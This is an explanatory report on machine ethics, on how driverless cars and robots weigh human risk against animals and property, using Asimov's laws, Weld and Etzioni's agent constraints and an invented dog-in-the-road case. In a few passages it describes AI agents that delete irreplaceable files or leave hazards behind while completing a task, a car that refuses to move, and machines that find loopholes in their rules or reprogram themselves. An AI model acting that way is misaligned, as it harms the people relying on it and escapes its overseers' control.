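# Writing Ethical Rules for Robots: Trading Off Human Life, Animals and Property

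## The problem: a machine that cannot avoid all harm

Machine ethics is the study of how machines should behave toward the people, animals and property that their actions affect. Part of it deals with situations in which a robot cannot avoid all harm and must do one kind of damage or another. A driverless car may have to either hit an animal or leave its lane. A delivery robot may have to scrape a parked bicycle to avoid a toddler. What the machine does then reflects a trade-off, meaning how much of one good, such as property, to give up to protect another, such as life. Designers or officials can write the trade-off down as an explicit rule, which other people can read, check and change. It can also go unstated, as a number in the software or a result of the machine's training.

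Most of the worked examples involve driverless cars, since they move fast and close to strangers. In *Why Ethics Matters for Autonomous Cars*, the philosopher Patrick Lin (2016) argued that a car cannot always avoid harm by stopping. On a wet road or with a truck close behind, braking hard can be more dangerous than steering round an obstacle or driving over a small one. Handing control back to the human does not solve the problem either. Lin cites simulator experiments in which distracted drivers needed up to 40 seconds to regain awareness of the road, while a typical accident requires a reaction within one or two. Some crashes are unavoidable, for instance when an animal darts out. Lin wrote that for those a car needs "crash-optimization", which means choosing the course likely to do the least harm.

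### How a robot chooses an action

Most accounts of a driving robot can be reduced to four steps: sense, predict, compare and act. Waymo (2020), the driverless-taxi company, expressed them as questions any driver must answer: where am I, what is around me, what will happen next, and what should I do? The first two questions cover sensing, the third covers prediction, and the last covers both comparing the options and acting.

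*An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) describes a planner built at the Technical University of Munich that samples many possible paths for the car. For each path, it estimates the risk to every road user by multiplying the probability of a collision by the harm the collision would do. It then sorts the paths into classes by whether they respect certain limits, including a maximum acceptable risk. The car starts along the best-scoring path in the best available class, and the planner repeats the process a moment later. In ordinary driving, the score takes into account comfort and progress as well as risk. When no path respects the limits, the score depends only on risk.

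A moral preference enters when the machine compares possible harms. Better sensors and predictions can help establish how far away the dog is and whether it will keep running, but how bad it would be to hit the dog is a moral question that no sensor can answer. The planner developed by Geisslinger and colleagues scores harm from 0 to 1, where 0 means a collision that hurts no human. They deliberately left out property damage because, in their view, personal injury clearly takes priority. A collision that killed a dog and injured no people would therefore score zero. The planner gives priority to collision-free paths when it can find any, so it would not head for the dog, but if a collision were unavoidable, the dog's death would add nothing to the harm score.

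Changing only whose risk a car tries to reduce can change what it does. Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026) tested this in simulations in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*. At one T-junction, a car that counted only its own risk turned left before another vehicle arrived. When it counted the other vehicles' risk, alone or together with its own, it stopped and let that vehicle pass. Over 683 scenarios, counting everybody's risk instead of only the car's raised the car's own risk cost by about 7 to 9% and lowered the risk cost for each other road user by 8 to 22%. Tolksdorf and colleagues note that balancing such interests currently falls mainly to the designer.

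Some of the comparison can happen before the machine has any options to choose from, and it is not always done by a separate piece of code. A car whose software never proposes a path across the centre line rules out that option without weighing it. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes a similar filter, a separate safety system that checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic law. Much of the rest can happen during training. According to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), the company's driving model learns in simulation from rewards and penalties, so engineers make part of the comparison when they decide what earns a penalty and how large it is.

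Tesla has gone further and uses one large neural network that takes in camera images and outputs steering and acceleration. In *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future*, Ashok Elluswamy (2025) gave the difficulty of writing human values in code as a reason for the change. One example was a puddle on a two-way road, which a car can avoid by entering the oncoming lane. It is hard to write a formula that weighs the unpleasantness of the puddle against the risk of the other lane, though the choice is obvious to a person who can see that the road is empty. A car with this kind of network still has a preference between the two, but it isn't written in any line of code.

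### Machines that follow rules and machines that reason with them

In *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, the philosopher James Moor sorted machines into four kinds of ethical agent. An ethical impact agent simply has effects that matter morally, as a digital watch does if it gets its owner to appointments on time. An implicit ethical agent has safety or honesty built into its design. Examples include aircraft devices that warn of approaching ground and cash machines that must hand out the right amount. An explicit ethical agent holds general principles, works out what they require in varied situations, and can resolve conflicts between them. Moor's example is Isaac Asimov's fictional robots, with their three laws. A full ethical agent also has consciousness and free will, like a normal adult human. Moor thought research should aim for explicit agents, because full agents might never exist and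 implicit ones were not enough.

A car that brakes hard for any obstacle is an implicit agent. A car that stored the principle "people before animals", identified the relevant facts and derived an action from them would look like an explicit agent. But the difference may sometimes be only one of degree, as Moor (2007) allowed in an earlier version of the argument, *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*.

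In *On the distinction between implicit and explicit ethical agency*, Dyrkolbotn, Pedersen and Slavkovik (2018) argue that a machine that picks the action with the best total from a table of numbers for the possible outcomes is no more an ethical reasoner than a calculator is. They would therefore class much of machine ethics as implicit agency. They count a machine as an explicit agent only if some theory of what counts as ethical predicts its behaviour better than any rival theory, and nobody can guarantee that it will always comply. The second condition has the odd consequence that a manufacturer who could prove that a car always acts well would thereby show it to be an implicit agent. The distinction matters in law because an implicit agent that does something it should not is defective, and ordinary product liability applies. Dyrkolbotn and colleagues think those rules no longer fit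 once a machine interprets its norms for itself.

A machine can therefore follow an explicit rule without being an explicit agent. A car could follow a published order of priorities exactly and still fail the test that Dyrkolbotn and colleagues set. Whether outsiders can inspect the trade-off depends on what the designers wrote down and disclosed, so even a very simple machine's trade-offs can be open to inspection.

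### The dog case

Suppose a driverless car is travelling at 50 km/h, and its sensors pick up a dog that has run out 12 metres ahead. The brakes take effect 0.3 seconds later and then slow the car by 8 metres per second every second (8 m/s²), which is hard braking on a good road. The car cannot stop in time:

- 50 km/h is 13.9 metres per second. In 0.3 seconds the car covers 13.9 × 0.3 = 4.2 metres, which leaves 7.8 metres for braking.
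- Under constant braking, the square of the final speed equals the square of the starting speed minus twice the braking rate times the distance. That gives 13.9² − (2 × 8 × 7.8) = 193 − 125 = 68.
- The square root of 68 is about 8.2 metres per second, or roughly 30 km/h.

The car needs a little over 16 metres to stop, so it is still doing about 30 km/h when it reaches the dog. From 40 km/h it would have stopped in 11 metres, one metre short of the dog, so whoever set the car's speed on that street had already made part of the choice. A human driver who took a full second to react would reach the dog before braking.

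The car has three options. The figures are invented, and no crash data lie behind them.

| Option | Dog | Risk that a person dies | Property damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brake in lane | Dies with probability 0.6 | 1 in 1,000,000 | $500 |
| Steer into a parked car | Safe | 1 in 100,000 | $9,000 |
| Steer into the oncoming lane | Safe | 1 in 5,000 | $1,000 (expected) |

The last damage figure is an average over possible outcomes. Often the lane is clear and nothing breaks, but occasionally the damage is expensive. Braking is the cheapest option and the safest for people, but it is the only one that endangers the dog.

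The set-up is realistic only at very short notice, because with more warning the car can brake in time. *ReactBench-AD* (2026), a test that inserts hazards into the path of driving models, uses the same braking limit of 8 m/s². With hazards half a second ahead, no braking within that limit could prevent the crash in 22% of the samples in one dataset and 28% in another. At the longer warning times in the test there were no such samples. Steering lets a car avoid more crashes. In simulations, *Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) found that strategies with steering avoided 81% of collisions, against 45% for an emergency stop alone. With 0.7 seconds or less to impact, no strategy avoided more than 27%, and with more than 1.3 seconds the steering strategies avoided all of them. At its starting speed, the car in the dog case is 0.86 seconds from impact,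 between those two times, where the outcome is uncertain, so the table is optimistic in treating the dog as safe whenever the car steers. *Dodging the Moose* (Gharavi, Baldi and colleagues, 2026) tested automated avoidance of a suddenly appearing obstacle on a real electric car.

AIhub's *Designing value-aligned autonomous vehicles* (2025) describes a similar dilemma, in which a dog runs onto a suburban road with a car coming the other way and a barrier on the right. It treats swerving either way as risking only material damage, because the oncoming car is also autonomous and might make room. That seems to understate the danger, since hitting a barrier or an oncoming car can kill people, so the dog case in this report assigns a human risk to each swerve. The paper behind the article, *Designing Value-Aligned Traffic Agents through Conflict Sensitivity* (Rakow, Collenette and colleagues, 2025),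 calls such situations value conflicts, in which every available option compromises some value that matters.

### Why every choice implies a trade-off

A car that brakes in its lane instead of steering into the parked car avoids $8,500 of damage and a nine-in-a-million risk of a human death, but it has a 0.6 chance of killing the dog. Dividing the damage and the human risk by 0.6 gives the equivalent trade-off if the dog were certain to die. On the figures in the table, anyone who defends braking must therefore think the dog's life matters less than about $14,000 of damage plus a 15-in-a-million risk of a human death, while anyone who defends steering into the parked car must think it matters more.

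Both swerves save the dog, but compared with the other swerve, taking the oncoming lane reduces expected damage by $8,000 and raises the risk that somebody dies by 190 in a million. A car that takes the oncoming lane trades human safety for property, even if nobody at the manufacturer ever discussed that trade.

A car's behavior trades some harms against others even if its software has no explicit rule for doing so. Suppose a car can only brake, and swerving around the dog would now mean hitting a soft hedge instead of the parked car, with $50 in scratches and no risk to anyone. The car still brakes and probably kills the dog, so its makers have in effect given the dog no weight against staying in lane. The trade-off can also favor animals. Elluswamy showed a Tesla waiting for the last of a group of chickens to cross the road, although there was no risk of a collision. This delayed the passengers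 for the chickens' sake, though no engineer had specified how much of the passengers' time a chicken was worth.

A machine's behaviour is limited evidence of its preferences. One action sets only an upper or lower limit on the weight the machine gives to the dog. A trained system may also brake in one case and swerve in a nearly identical one, and then there is no single trade-off to infer.

Manufacturers tend to object to the whole exercise. Stanford HAI's interview *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars* portrays them as rejecting the idea that they program answers to trolley problems, the philosophers' puzzles about whom to let die, and saying that they program cars to be safe. This objection is reasonable for puzzles in which a car picks its victim by age, but weaker for the dog case, which doesn't involve ranking one person's life above another's. Programming a car to be safe still leaves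 open how small a risk to people must be before it is worth taking to save an animal or $8,000. Lin held that people cannot discover such values through engineering and have to stipulate them. Lin added that a startled driver has an excuse for choosing badly in half a second, but a programmer doesn't work under that time pressure.

Proposals for writing such rules repeatedly use two simple forms. A strict ranking puts the concerns in order and considers a lower one only when the options are equal on every higher one. An expected-cost rule multiplies the probability of each possible harm by its assigned cost and adds up the results. Teller and Lombrozo (2014) proposed a similar calculation in *Consideration of risks in active sensing for an autonomous vehicle*, a Google patent, for deciding whether a car should take a risk to get a better view. Either form of rule must give the dog a rank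 or a cost, which depends on the dog's moral status, meaning whether, and how much, its interests count for their own sake.

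## Early arguments for writing the rules down

Much of the early writing on rules for robots starts from three laws that the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov set out in his short story *Runaround* (1942). Under the First Law, a robot may not injure a human being or, by doing nothing, let one come to harm. Under the Second, it must obey human orders unless they conflict with the First. Under the Third, it must protect its own existence unless that conflicts with the other two. The science journalist M. Mitchell Waldrop wrote in *A Question of Responsibility* (1987) that Asimov was tired of stories in which robots destroy their creators, and imagined the laws as safeguards that engineers would build into every robot's brain.

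As worded, the laws strictly rank human safety first, obedience second and the robot's own survival third. They leave out animals, and the only property they protect is the robot itself. If a driverless car followed them, the dog and the parked car would count only if somebody had ordered it to spare dogs and parked cars, and then only where sparing them put no person at risk.

### Laws without quantities

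*Runaround* is about a conflict between two of the laws. As Robohub retells it, a robot called Speedy has orders to fetch some selenium but retreats from a dangerous gas. At a safe distance, it turns back for the selenium, meets the gas again, and ends up going in circles. Its human companions break the loop by putting themselves in danger, so that the First Law overrides everything else.

Asimov's laws as worded rank the robot's concerns, but in the story the robot also weighs them by strength. If only the ranking mattered, Speedy would go in however dangerous the gas was, because obedience comes before self-preservation. In *Asimov's Laws of Robotics* (1993), the Australian computing consultant Roger Clarke explained that Speedy has a weak order to approach and a strong tendency to protect itself, so it circles along the line where the two are equal.

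The statistician I. J. Good raised the same problem in *Ethical Machines* (1982), recalling that he had at first thought the laws too unquantitative to be compatible with one another. In the dog case, each of the car's three options carries some risk that a person dies. If any risk counts as harm, the First Law rules out all three, but if only harm that is certain to happen counts, it rules out none, and the car could swerve into the oncoming lane. To get a usable answer, somebody has to decide how much risk is too much, and the laws don't set a threshold.

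Asimov's robots set the number by judgement. Clarke's example is an early story in which the robot Robbie snatches a girl from the path of a tractor and knocks the breath out of her. Strictly, Robbie injures a human being, but it judges that injury smaller than the one it prevents. Clarke found the stories less consistent about harder comparisons, such as weighing a likely minor harm to one person against an unlikely serious harm to another, which a driving robot has to do all the time.

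### Why a machine might need more explicit principles than a person

Programmers had trouble with Asimov's Three Laws well before there were robots to use them in. A contributor to a 1977 anthology from the magazine Creative Computing wrote that all computers so far had some form of the Second and Third Laws, but could not see how to include all three in a real machine.

Good nevertheless thought that explicit principles were necessary. His argument was that machines were gaining power, and that as they did so they would need more explicit principles than people do. He listed the weight of animals among the problems that nobody had solved. He also expected the issue to arise soon, and in offices before it arose in robots, because computer aids to administration would have to put values on human life. Road-safety studies already did so. Anyone who decides whether a safer junction is worth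 its price is comparing money with lives, and a program that helps with the decision needs a figure to work with. (Governments now publish such figures, and Good also suggested that a machine might learn its ethics from examples.)

Waldrop argued that machines need more spelled out than people do because a computer, like a Martian, starts with no knowledge of human beings, so they have to explain themselves to it from the beginning. A new driver already knows that a child matters more than a bicycle, but nobody could assume that about a computer in 1987. Modern systems learn much of this background from large amounts of human writing and driving, which weakens the comparison, though nobody can tell from this alone which trade-offs they have learned.

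Waldrop also argued that an intelligent machine, however well informed, will have values and aims built into it even if no programmer meant to put them there. Waldrop concluded that people should therefore think about those values carefully and explicitly. Waldrop pointed to a possible method in the work of the computer scientist Jaime Carbonell, whose programs used hierarchies of goals to guide their reasoning. A similar hierarchy might hold ethical goals. Waldrop expected the hard part to be defining the ethical concepts precisely.

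In *Towards the Ethical Robot* (1991), the computer scientist James Gips tried to say what such a program would contain. Gips dismissed Asimov's laws as "laws for slaves" and wanted robots that behaved like ethical people. A robot that judged actions by their results would need four things: a description of the situation, a way to generate possible actions, a way to predict what each would lead to, and a method of evaluating the outcome. The ethics is in the last of these. Gips wrote the general form of the evaluation as

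Σ wᵢpᵢ

where pᵢ is how well things go for person i, wᵢ is the weight that person gets, and Σ means adding up over everybody. Different moralities correspond to different weights. An egoist gives themselves a weight of 1 and everybody else 0. An altruist gives themselves 0 and others something positive. A utilitarian weights everyone equally, and somebody worried about justice might give more weight to people who are badly off.

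The sum runs over persons, so Gips had to ask who or what counts as one. The paper's candidates include strangers, foetuses, whales and robots, but Gips did not settle the question. The right choice in the dog case depends on the answer. If any death is a loss of one unit, a person has a weight of 1, and property doesn't count, then multiplying each loss by its weight and probability gives the expected loss. For braking, this is 0.000001 for the risk to people plus 0.6 times the dog's weight. For steering into the parked car, it is 0.00001. The two are equal when the dog's weight is 0.000009 ÷ 0.6 = 0.000015. The car should steer into the parked car if the dog's weight is higher than that, and brake if it is lower. On these assumptions, anyone who prefers braking thinks that one person's death is worse than the deaths of about 67,000 dogs. Many people would accept that on reflection, but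 few would have guessed that their preference implied such a large number.

Gips was not convinced that adding up well-being across individuals could work, because nobody knows how to measure it in a way that allows this. Duties seemed more promising to Gips, who gave the example of ten moral rules by the philosopher Bernard Gert, beginning with "Don't kill". But rules can conflict. Gert's test for breaking a rule is whether an impartial rational person could publicly allow it, which Gips thought reasonable but hard to program.

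This difficulty was also one reason to try. Gips quoted the computer scientist Donald Knuth's view that people do not really understand something until they can express it as an algorithm. Gips had found that ethical systems which seemed well worked out were often not nearly detailed enough to program, and hoped that the attempt would expose their assumptions. "People before animals", for example, sounds complete, but a programmer would still have to decide whether a one-in-a-million risk to a person outweighs a dog's life. Knuth's standard is high, though, and some people doubt that all moral judgement could meet it.

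### What Asimov's stories revealed about the laws

Clarke treated half a century of Asimov's fiction as a set of thought experiments in design, and asked whether laws of this kind could control real machines. Much of the trouble came from what the words meant. In one story, a robot told to pull a bar towards itself "firmly" bends the bar and ruins the controls, because it is much stronger than a person. In another, a mind-reading robot counts hurt feelings as harm, so it tells people whatever they want to hear. Clarke also pointed out that a designer could define "human" by skin colour or accent, which would change whom the First Law protects even if its wording stayed the same.

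Deadlock was another recurring problem. Speedy's circling comes from a conflict between two laws, but a single law can also cause deadlock if two people are in equal danger and the robot can save only one. Clarke's remedy, which one of Asimov's later novels also uses, is for the robot to choose arbitrarily. A robot can also lose its chance to act by analysing for too long, and the car in the dog case has 0.86 seconds.

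Clarke called the laws incomplete because their frame of reference is entirely human and they give no recognition to plants or animals. Part of the concern was that a later culture might care more about plants and animals than people did in the 1990s, and would then want to change the machines it had inherited. Clarke thought this would be difficult because most of a machine's values would be implicit, with effects "scattered across a system" rather than confined to one replaceable part.

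Explicit rules have a practical advantage, however much one thinks animals matter. If the weight a robot gives a dog's life is one number in one file, a regulator can ask the manufacturer to double it and check the result. Nobody can locate that weight when it results from thousands of small penalties in training.

Clarke nevertheless ended up sceptical of rules. Fixing Asimov's laws took a series of additions, including a law against building robots that are not subject to the laws and a law requiring robots to carry out their programmed duties, and each addition made the set more complicated. Clarke expected that a political process for agreeing on real laws would produce a document full of "fuzzy generalities" that nobody could program, and he concluded that a set of rules cannot reliably constrain robots. His evidence, however, is fiction. Asimov chose situations in which the laws would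 fail because his plots depended on it, and he credited the ambiguity in the laws' 61 words with giving him new plots. The stories illustrate many ways in which laws can go wrong, but they can't show how often real ones would.

### Turning "do no harm" into code

In *The First Law of Robotics* (1994), the computer scientists Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni put part of Asimov's law into a form that a program could use. They were interested mainly in software agents, programs that carry out tasks on a computer for a user. In one of their examples, an agent told to get disk use below 90% does so by deleting irreplaceable files. In another, a construction robot fills a pothole as asked but leaves a steamroller and an oil slick in the middle of a busy highway.

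Weld and Etzioni proposed two kinds of constraint on an agent's plans. W₀ is the state of the world at the start, Wⱼ is the state after step j of the plan, and Wₙ is the state after the last step. C is a condition the user cares about, and W ⊨ C means that C is true in state W.

- dont-disturb(C) requires that if C is true at the start, it stays true after every step. If W₀ ⊨ C, then Wⱼ ⊨ C for every j from 1 to n.
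- restore(C) requires only that C is true again at the end. If W₀ ⊨ C, then Wₙ ⊨ C, unless the user's goal itself requires C to be false.

A dont-disturb constraint overrides the user's orders, which in turn override a restore constraint. An agent should refuse to destroy valuable files even if the user tells it to free up space, but it may leave a file uncompressed if there is no other way to do its job.

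Both constraints apply only to changes the agent itself makes. If a user wants certain files kept private and one of them is already public, dont-disturb does not require the agent to hide it. The constraints therefore leave out the half of Asimov's First Law that deals with harm through inaction. Weld and Etzioni considered adding it, but worried that an agent with a duty to prevent all harm might neglect useful work to look for dangers. They also suspected that users would find such an agent extremely annoying.

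The agent checks each action before adding it to the plan. Suppose the constraint is that every file must either exist on disk or have a copy on tape, and the agent is considering deleting a paper. It works out that deletion would break the constraint if there is no copy on tape. It then looks for a way round:

1. If the harmful effect was already true at the start, the agent can ignore it.
2. If the effect occurs only under some condition, the agent can make sure that the condition is false.
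3. The agent can add a step that makes the effect harmless, in this case copying the paper to tape first.
4. If none of these works, the agent drops the action and looks for another way to reach the goal.

This is more precise than Asimov's wording. "Harm" no longer needs interpreting, because the user has listed the conditions that matter, and a program can check them quickly. The list could include animals as easily as files. Weld and Etzioni chose constraints partly for speed. The main alternative was to give the agent a scale of how good each outcome is, but the agent might then have to examine every possible plan to find the best one.

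The method does not carry over well to a car at 50 km/h. Weld and Etzioni assumed that the agent knows the whole situation, that nothing changes unless the agent changes it, and that every action has a predictable result. On those assumptions, an agent can always keep every dont-disturb constraint by doing nothing, so refusing to act is safe. But if a moving car has the constraints "the dog stays alive", "no person dies" and "the parked car stays undamaged", each of the three manoeuvres might break at least one. If the car carries out none of them, it hits the dog at full speed.

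The car needs a way to decide which constraint to break, and by how much. Weld and Etzioni acknowledged this gap, remarking that making an omelette means breaking some eggs and that the question is how many. One problem they left for others was whether an agent could handle trade-offs without the heavy computation they had avoided. Their restore constraint does help with the dog case, because it recognises that some damage can be repaired afterwards. This is true of the damage to the parked car but not of the harm to the dog.

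### The argument in steps

None of these writers laid out the whole case for explicit rules, but their points fit together into one argument:

1. Machines that act among people will sometimes have to choose between options that each damage something of value.
2. Whatever a machine does in such a situation favours one harm over another, and this includes braking, stopping or carrying on.
3. If nobody has stated how the machine should choose, its choice depends on things that people decided for other reasons or did not decide at all.
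4. People can examine, dispute and correct a written trade-off more easily than one that nobody has stated.
5. When a machine's choices put others at risk, people should be able to examine, dispute and correct them.
6. Therefore designers or officials should write the trade-off down.

The claim that conflicts will arise has met the most resistance. In *Enough with the Trolley problem, already* (2013), Brad Templeton, a writer on driverless cars, replied that such dramatic choices are extremely rare and much less important than many other problems. Davnall (2019), a philosopher at the University of Liverpool, went further and argued that if a car does face such a dilemma, braking in a straight line is always less risky than swerving. Strategies with steering avoided far more collisions than an emergency stop did in the simulations in *Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous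 Vehicles*. This seems to conflict with Davnall's claim, but that claim covers only cases in which there is something to hit either way.

Even if Davnall is right, the car makes a trade-off. "Brake in a straight line" is a short, explicit rule. In the dog case, it is the safest option for people but the worst for the dog. Conflicts don't have to be dramatic. Planetizen's *Macabre Ethical Dilemmas* gives the example of a car that must either side-swipe another vehicle or let one hit it from behind.

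Without a published statement, outsiders cannot tell whether a trade-off was deliberate or accidental, or whether an accidental one is good. The argument about unstated choices depends only on this claim. It would be an overstatement to say that every unpublished trade-off is an accident, since a company may have discussed it at length and kept the answer private. An accidental trade-off may also turn out to be a good one.

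The argument also rests on a moral premise about what people should be able to do, which early writers mostly took for granted. Clarke came closest to defending it. Asimov's laws protect every human equally, whether or not they own the robot, while companies normally design computer systems to benefit the owner. Clarke thought that other people affected by a system deserved a say in it. For a car, those people include anyone in the oncoming lane.

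Not everyone agreed that writing instructions into machines was wise. In *Ethics for Machines* (2000), the computer scientist J. Storrs Hall warned against simply programming future machines to treat human beings as a special case. He argued that machines cleverer than their makers would find the loopholes or reprogram themselves, so he wanted to give them a general conscience. Hall's objection is to relying on written rules for control. It does not count against writing rules so that people can see what a car will do, and a car whose behaviour comes from training can still be tested against a published standard.

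### Human drivers manage without a written rule

Driving tests don't cover how much property damage is acceptable to avoid hitting a dog, and people can drive for decades without forming a view on it. When an animal runs into the road, they react somehow, and usually nobody blames them. Hall observed that most people learn moral rules by osmosis, much as they learn the grammar of their native language. If unwritten judgement is good enough for human drivers, it is fair to ask why a self-driving car should need written rules.

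Part of the reply is that designers decide in advance. Templeton, although impatient with the whole debate, noted that a human driver acts on a gut reaction, whereas a robot's "gut" is how people programmed it, well before the event. The programmers therefore lack the excuse that Lin allowed a startled driver.

They also decide for every car that runs their software. One driver who meets the dog once and swerves into the oncoming lane will get away with it 4,999 times out of 5,000, and may reasonably conclude that it was a safe thing to do. A manufacturer sees the other end of the distribution. If cars with the same software meet the dog case 100,000 times, the invented figures give these totals:

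| What every car does | Dogs killed | Expected human deaths | Property damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brake in lane | 60,000 | 0.1 | $50 million |
| Steer into a parked car | 0 | 1 | $900 million |
| Steer into the oncoming lane | 0 | 20 | $100 million |

Nobody would leave a choice between these rows to whichever option the software happened to favour. Human drivers produce totals too, but no one person chooses them, because some drivers brake and others swerve. A fleet follows one decision, so a bad one is repeated until someone changes it. A bad written rule is repeated too, but people can find the mistake by reading the rule, possibly before the 20 deaths.

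The reply shows why designers should choose deliberately. The argument that they should also publish the choice still depends on the claim that people at risk are entitled to see it.

Templeton instead argued that human drivers already have written rules in the form of traffic law. The law settles who has the right of way in almost every situation, so companies will program cars to stay in their lane and brake, and leaving the lane and hurting someone would bring a huge liability. If people dislike the result, Templeton thought, policymakers should change the law rather than leave carmakers to decide for themselves. Lin, however, argued in *The Ethics of Autonomous Cars*, an essay on the website of Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society (CIS), that programming a car to follow the law slavishly might be foolish and dangerous. Lin thought it better to consider the ethics beforehand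 than to react after a public backlash.

Templeton's proposal amounts to explicit rules taken from traffic law. It works well for conflicts between road users, which rights of way are meant to settle. A dog has no right of way, however, so the car's treatment of it would be a side effect of rules that legislators wrote for another purpose, though the result might still be right.

Templeton's strongest point was that if lawyers or lawmakers insist on a satisfactory answer before they allow driverless cars, and the cars would have saved lives, people will die during the wait. This is an argument against delaying the technology until philosophers agree, but it is compatible with the case for explicit rules, because officials can adopt a provisional rule and revise it later.

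### Early cases of a car and an animal

Animals appeared in plans for driverless vehicles before anyone treated them as a moral problem. Steven Schuster's patent *Obstacle avoidance processing method for vehicles using an automated highway system*, whose international version dates from 1998, describes a highway with lanes reserved for automated cars. Its list of possible obstacles includes animals, fallen debris, loose tyres and stalled vehicles. When a sensor detects an object, the cars brake lightly while the system locates it. The system then chooses between braking hard and changing lanes at three decision times, with fewer manoeuvres still possible each time.

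The system picks the action with the smallest expected drop in the car's forward speed from a collision. Schuster reasoned that, over many incidents, this would also keep down injuries and property damage. The drop in speed is a sensible measure of danger to the people in the car, but when it is applied to animals, an animal's value depends on its mass. If a 1,500 kg car hits a 30 kg dog at 30 km/h and carries it along, the car loses about 0.6 km/h. If it hits a stationary car of its own weight at that speed, it loses about 15 km/h. Hitting the dog therefore counts as very minor and hitting a hedgehog as almost nothing, while hitting a moose would count for a great deal. The patent contains no statement that small animals matter less than large ones. That ordering follows from a formula Schuster chose for another reason, which is what Waldrop had warned about.

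By October 2013, people were using animals as examples in the ethical debate about driverless cars. Templeton's article, which drew its first comment on 11 October, lists the dilemmas then being proposed. One is a choice between a person and a dog. A similar one is whether to hit a deer or add risk by swerving round it into the oncoming lane. Templeton was collecting other people's suggestions, so the idea must be older than the article, but there is no good evidence of who had it first.

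In the paper *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems and Animals* (2014), Oliver Bendel, a Swiss specialist in information systems and machine ethics, cited an estimate that one million animals are killed on American roads every day and argued that driver-assistance technology could save many of them. In Bendel's view, a system that brakes automatically in response to an animal makes a morally relevant decision, because it affects the animal's well-being. Bendel noted that the decision gets harder when another car is following closely, since braking may then endanger people.

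Bendel's view of what makes an animal matter was nearly the reverse of what Schuster's formula implies. Bendel considered size less relevant than the capacity to suffer, along with factors such as the animal's age and health and whether its species was endangered. A car applying these criteria would need to recognise a great deal, so Bendel wanted sensors that could tell people from animals and one species from another. Templeton had seen that requirement as a reason for caution, because a car with a rule that puts people above dogs has to distinguish a dog from a crawling baby and may get it wrong. A car that avoids everything of roughly the right shape does not have to make that distinction.

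## Ranking: people first, then animals and property

The shortest explicit rule for the dog case is to protect people first, then animals, then property. Official bodies mostly use some version of it, and engineers have built driving software around it. With a ranking, nobody has to put a price on a life. But like Asimov's laws, it doesn't specify how large a risk has to be before it counts.

### Strict ranking

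Give each option x three scores: H(x) for the probability that a person dies, A(x) for the expected harm to animals, and P(x) for the expected damage to property. Under a strict ranking in that order, x beats y if

- H(x) < H(y), or
- H(x) = H(y) and A(x) < A(y), or
- H(x) = H(y), A(x) = A(y) and P(x) < P(y).

Philosophers call this lexical priority, because dictionaries order words the same way. The second letter matters only for words that share a first letter.

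In the dog case, braking carries the lowest human risk (1 in a million, against 10 for hitting the parked car and 200 for entering the oncoming lane), so the car brakes without considering the dog. The size of the difference in human risk doesn't matter, so the car would still brake if hitting the parked car carried a human risk of 1.001 in a million and cost nothing.

A strict ranking considers animals and property only when two manoeuvres carry exactly the same risk to people, which hardly ever happens on a real road. An animal in second place therefore gets about as much protection as one that isn't on the list. The exception is software that rounds its risk estimates or treats very small ones as zero. This creates ties, so animals start to count, but it also lets the vehicle accept a slightly higher risk to people to spare an animal, and nobody has discussed how much higher that risk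 may be.

A strict ranking has some advantages. No number of dented cars justifies endangering a person, and a company can't quietly accept slightly more risk to people to lower its repair bills. An inspector can also check the rule easily, by asking whether the car took the option with the lowest risk to people.

Nobody drives by a strict ranking of people over animals and property. Goodall (2014) pointed out in *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes* that a car which took Asimov's First Law literally might refuse to shift into gear, because entering traffic carries some risk of injuring someone. A strict ranking has the same consequence if it applies all the time. Rule-writers avoid this by applying the ranking only in emergencies, but then somebody has to decide when an emergency begins. If the ranking takes effect only when a dog appears, it is too late to influence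 how fast the car approaches.

### Adding a tolerance

With a tolerance, the car treats small differences in human risk as ties. Suppose the tolerance is 10 in a million. The car finds the option with the lowest human risk, keeps every option within 10 in a million of it, and compares only those on the next tier. Braking has the lowest risk, at 1 in a million, so the limit is 11 in a million. The car therefore keeps the parked-car option, at 10 in a million, and drops the oncoming-lane option, at 200 in a million.

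Braking and hitting the parked car now tie on human safety, so the choice depends on how animals and property are ranked. If animals rank above property, the car steers into the parked car to save the dog. It would do so even if the extra damage were $8 million instead of $8,500. If property ranks above animals, the car brakes. If the two share a tier, the ranking doesn't settle the choice, because braking is better for property and hitting the parked car is better for the dog. Someone then has to decide how much property damage to accept to save a dog.

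The size of the tolerance can matter more than the order of the tiers. With animals above property, the results for the dog case are:

| Tolerance above the safest option | Options that tie on human safety | What the car does |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 9 in a million | Braking only | Brakes |
| 9 to just under 199 in a million | Braking, parked car | Hits the parked car |
| 199 in a million or more | All three | Takes the oncoming lane |

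The last row is alarming because a rule that ranks people first makes the car swerve into oncoming traffic to save money. Once all three options tie on human safety, both swerves save the dog, so the property tier decides between them, and swerving into the oncoming lane does $8,000 less damage.

Even a tolerance of 1 in 100,000 allows up to one extra human death for the sake of the dogs over 100,000 dog cases. Some people will find this trade obviously good and others outrageous, which is a reason to publish the number.

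### How a tolerance can send the choice in a circle

Tolerance also creates a logical problem when a rule compares options two at a time. Take a variant of the dog case with three new options and, again, invented figures:

| Option | Risk that a person dies | Probability that the dog dies |
|---|---|---|
| Brake in lane | 0 | 0.6 |
| Edge over | 0.8 in 100,000 | 0.3 |
| Swerve | 1.6 in 100,000 | 0 |

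The rule treats any two options within 1 in 100,000 of each other as equally safe for people, and then looks at the dog.

- Edging over beats braking. The human risks are 0.8 apart, which counts as a tie, and the dog is better off.
- Swerving beats edging over for the same reason.
- Braking beats swerving. Here the human risks are 1.6 apart, so human safety decides.

Every option loses to one of the others, so there is no best option. If the software compared the winner of each comparison with the next option, its final choice would depend on the order in which it considered them.

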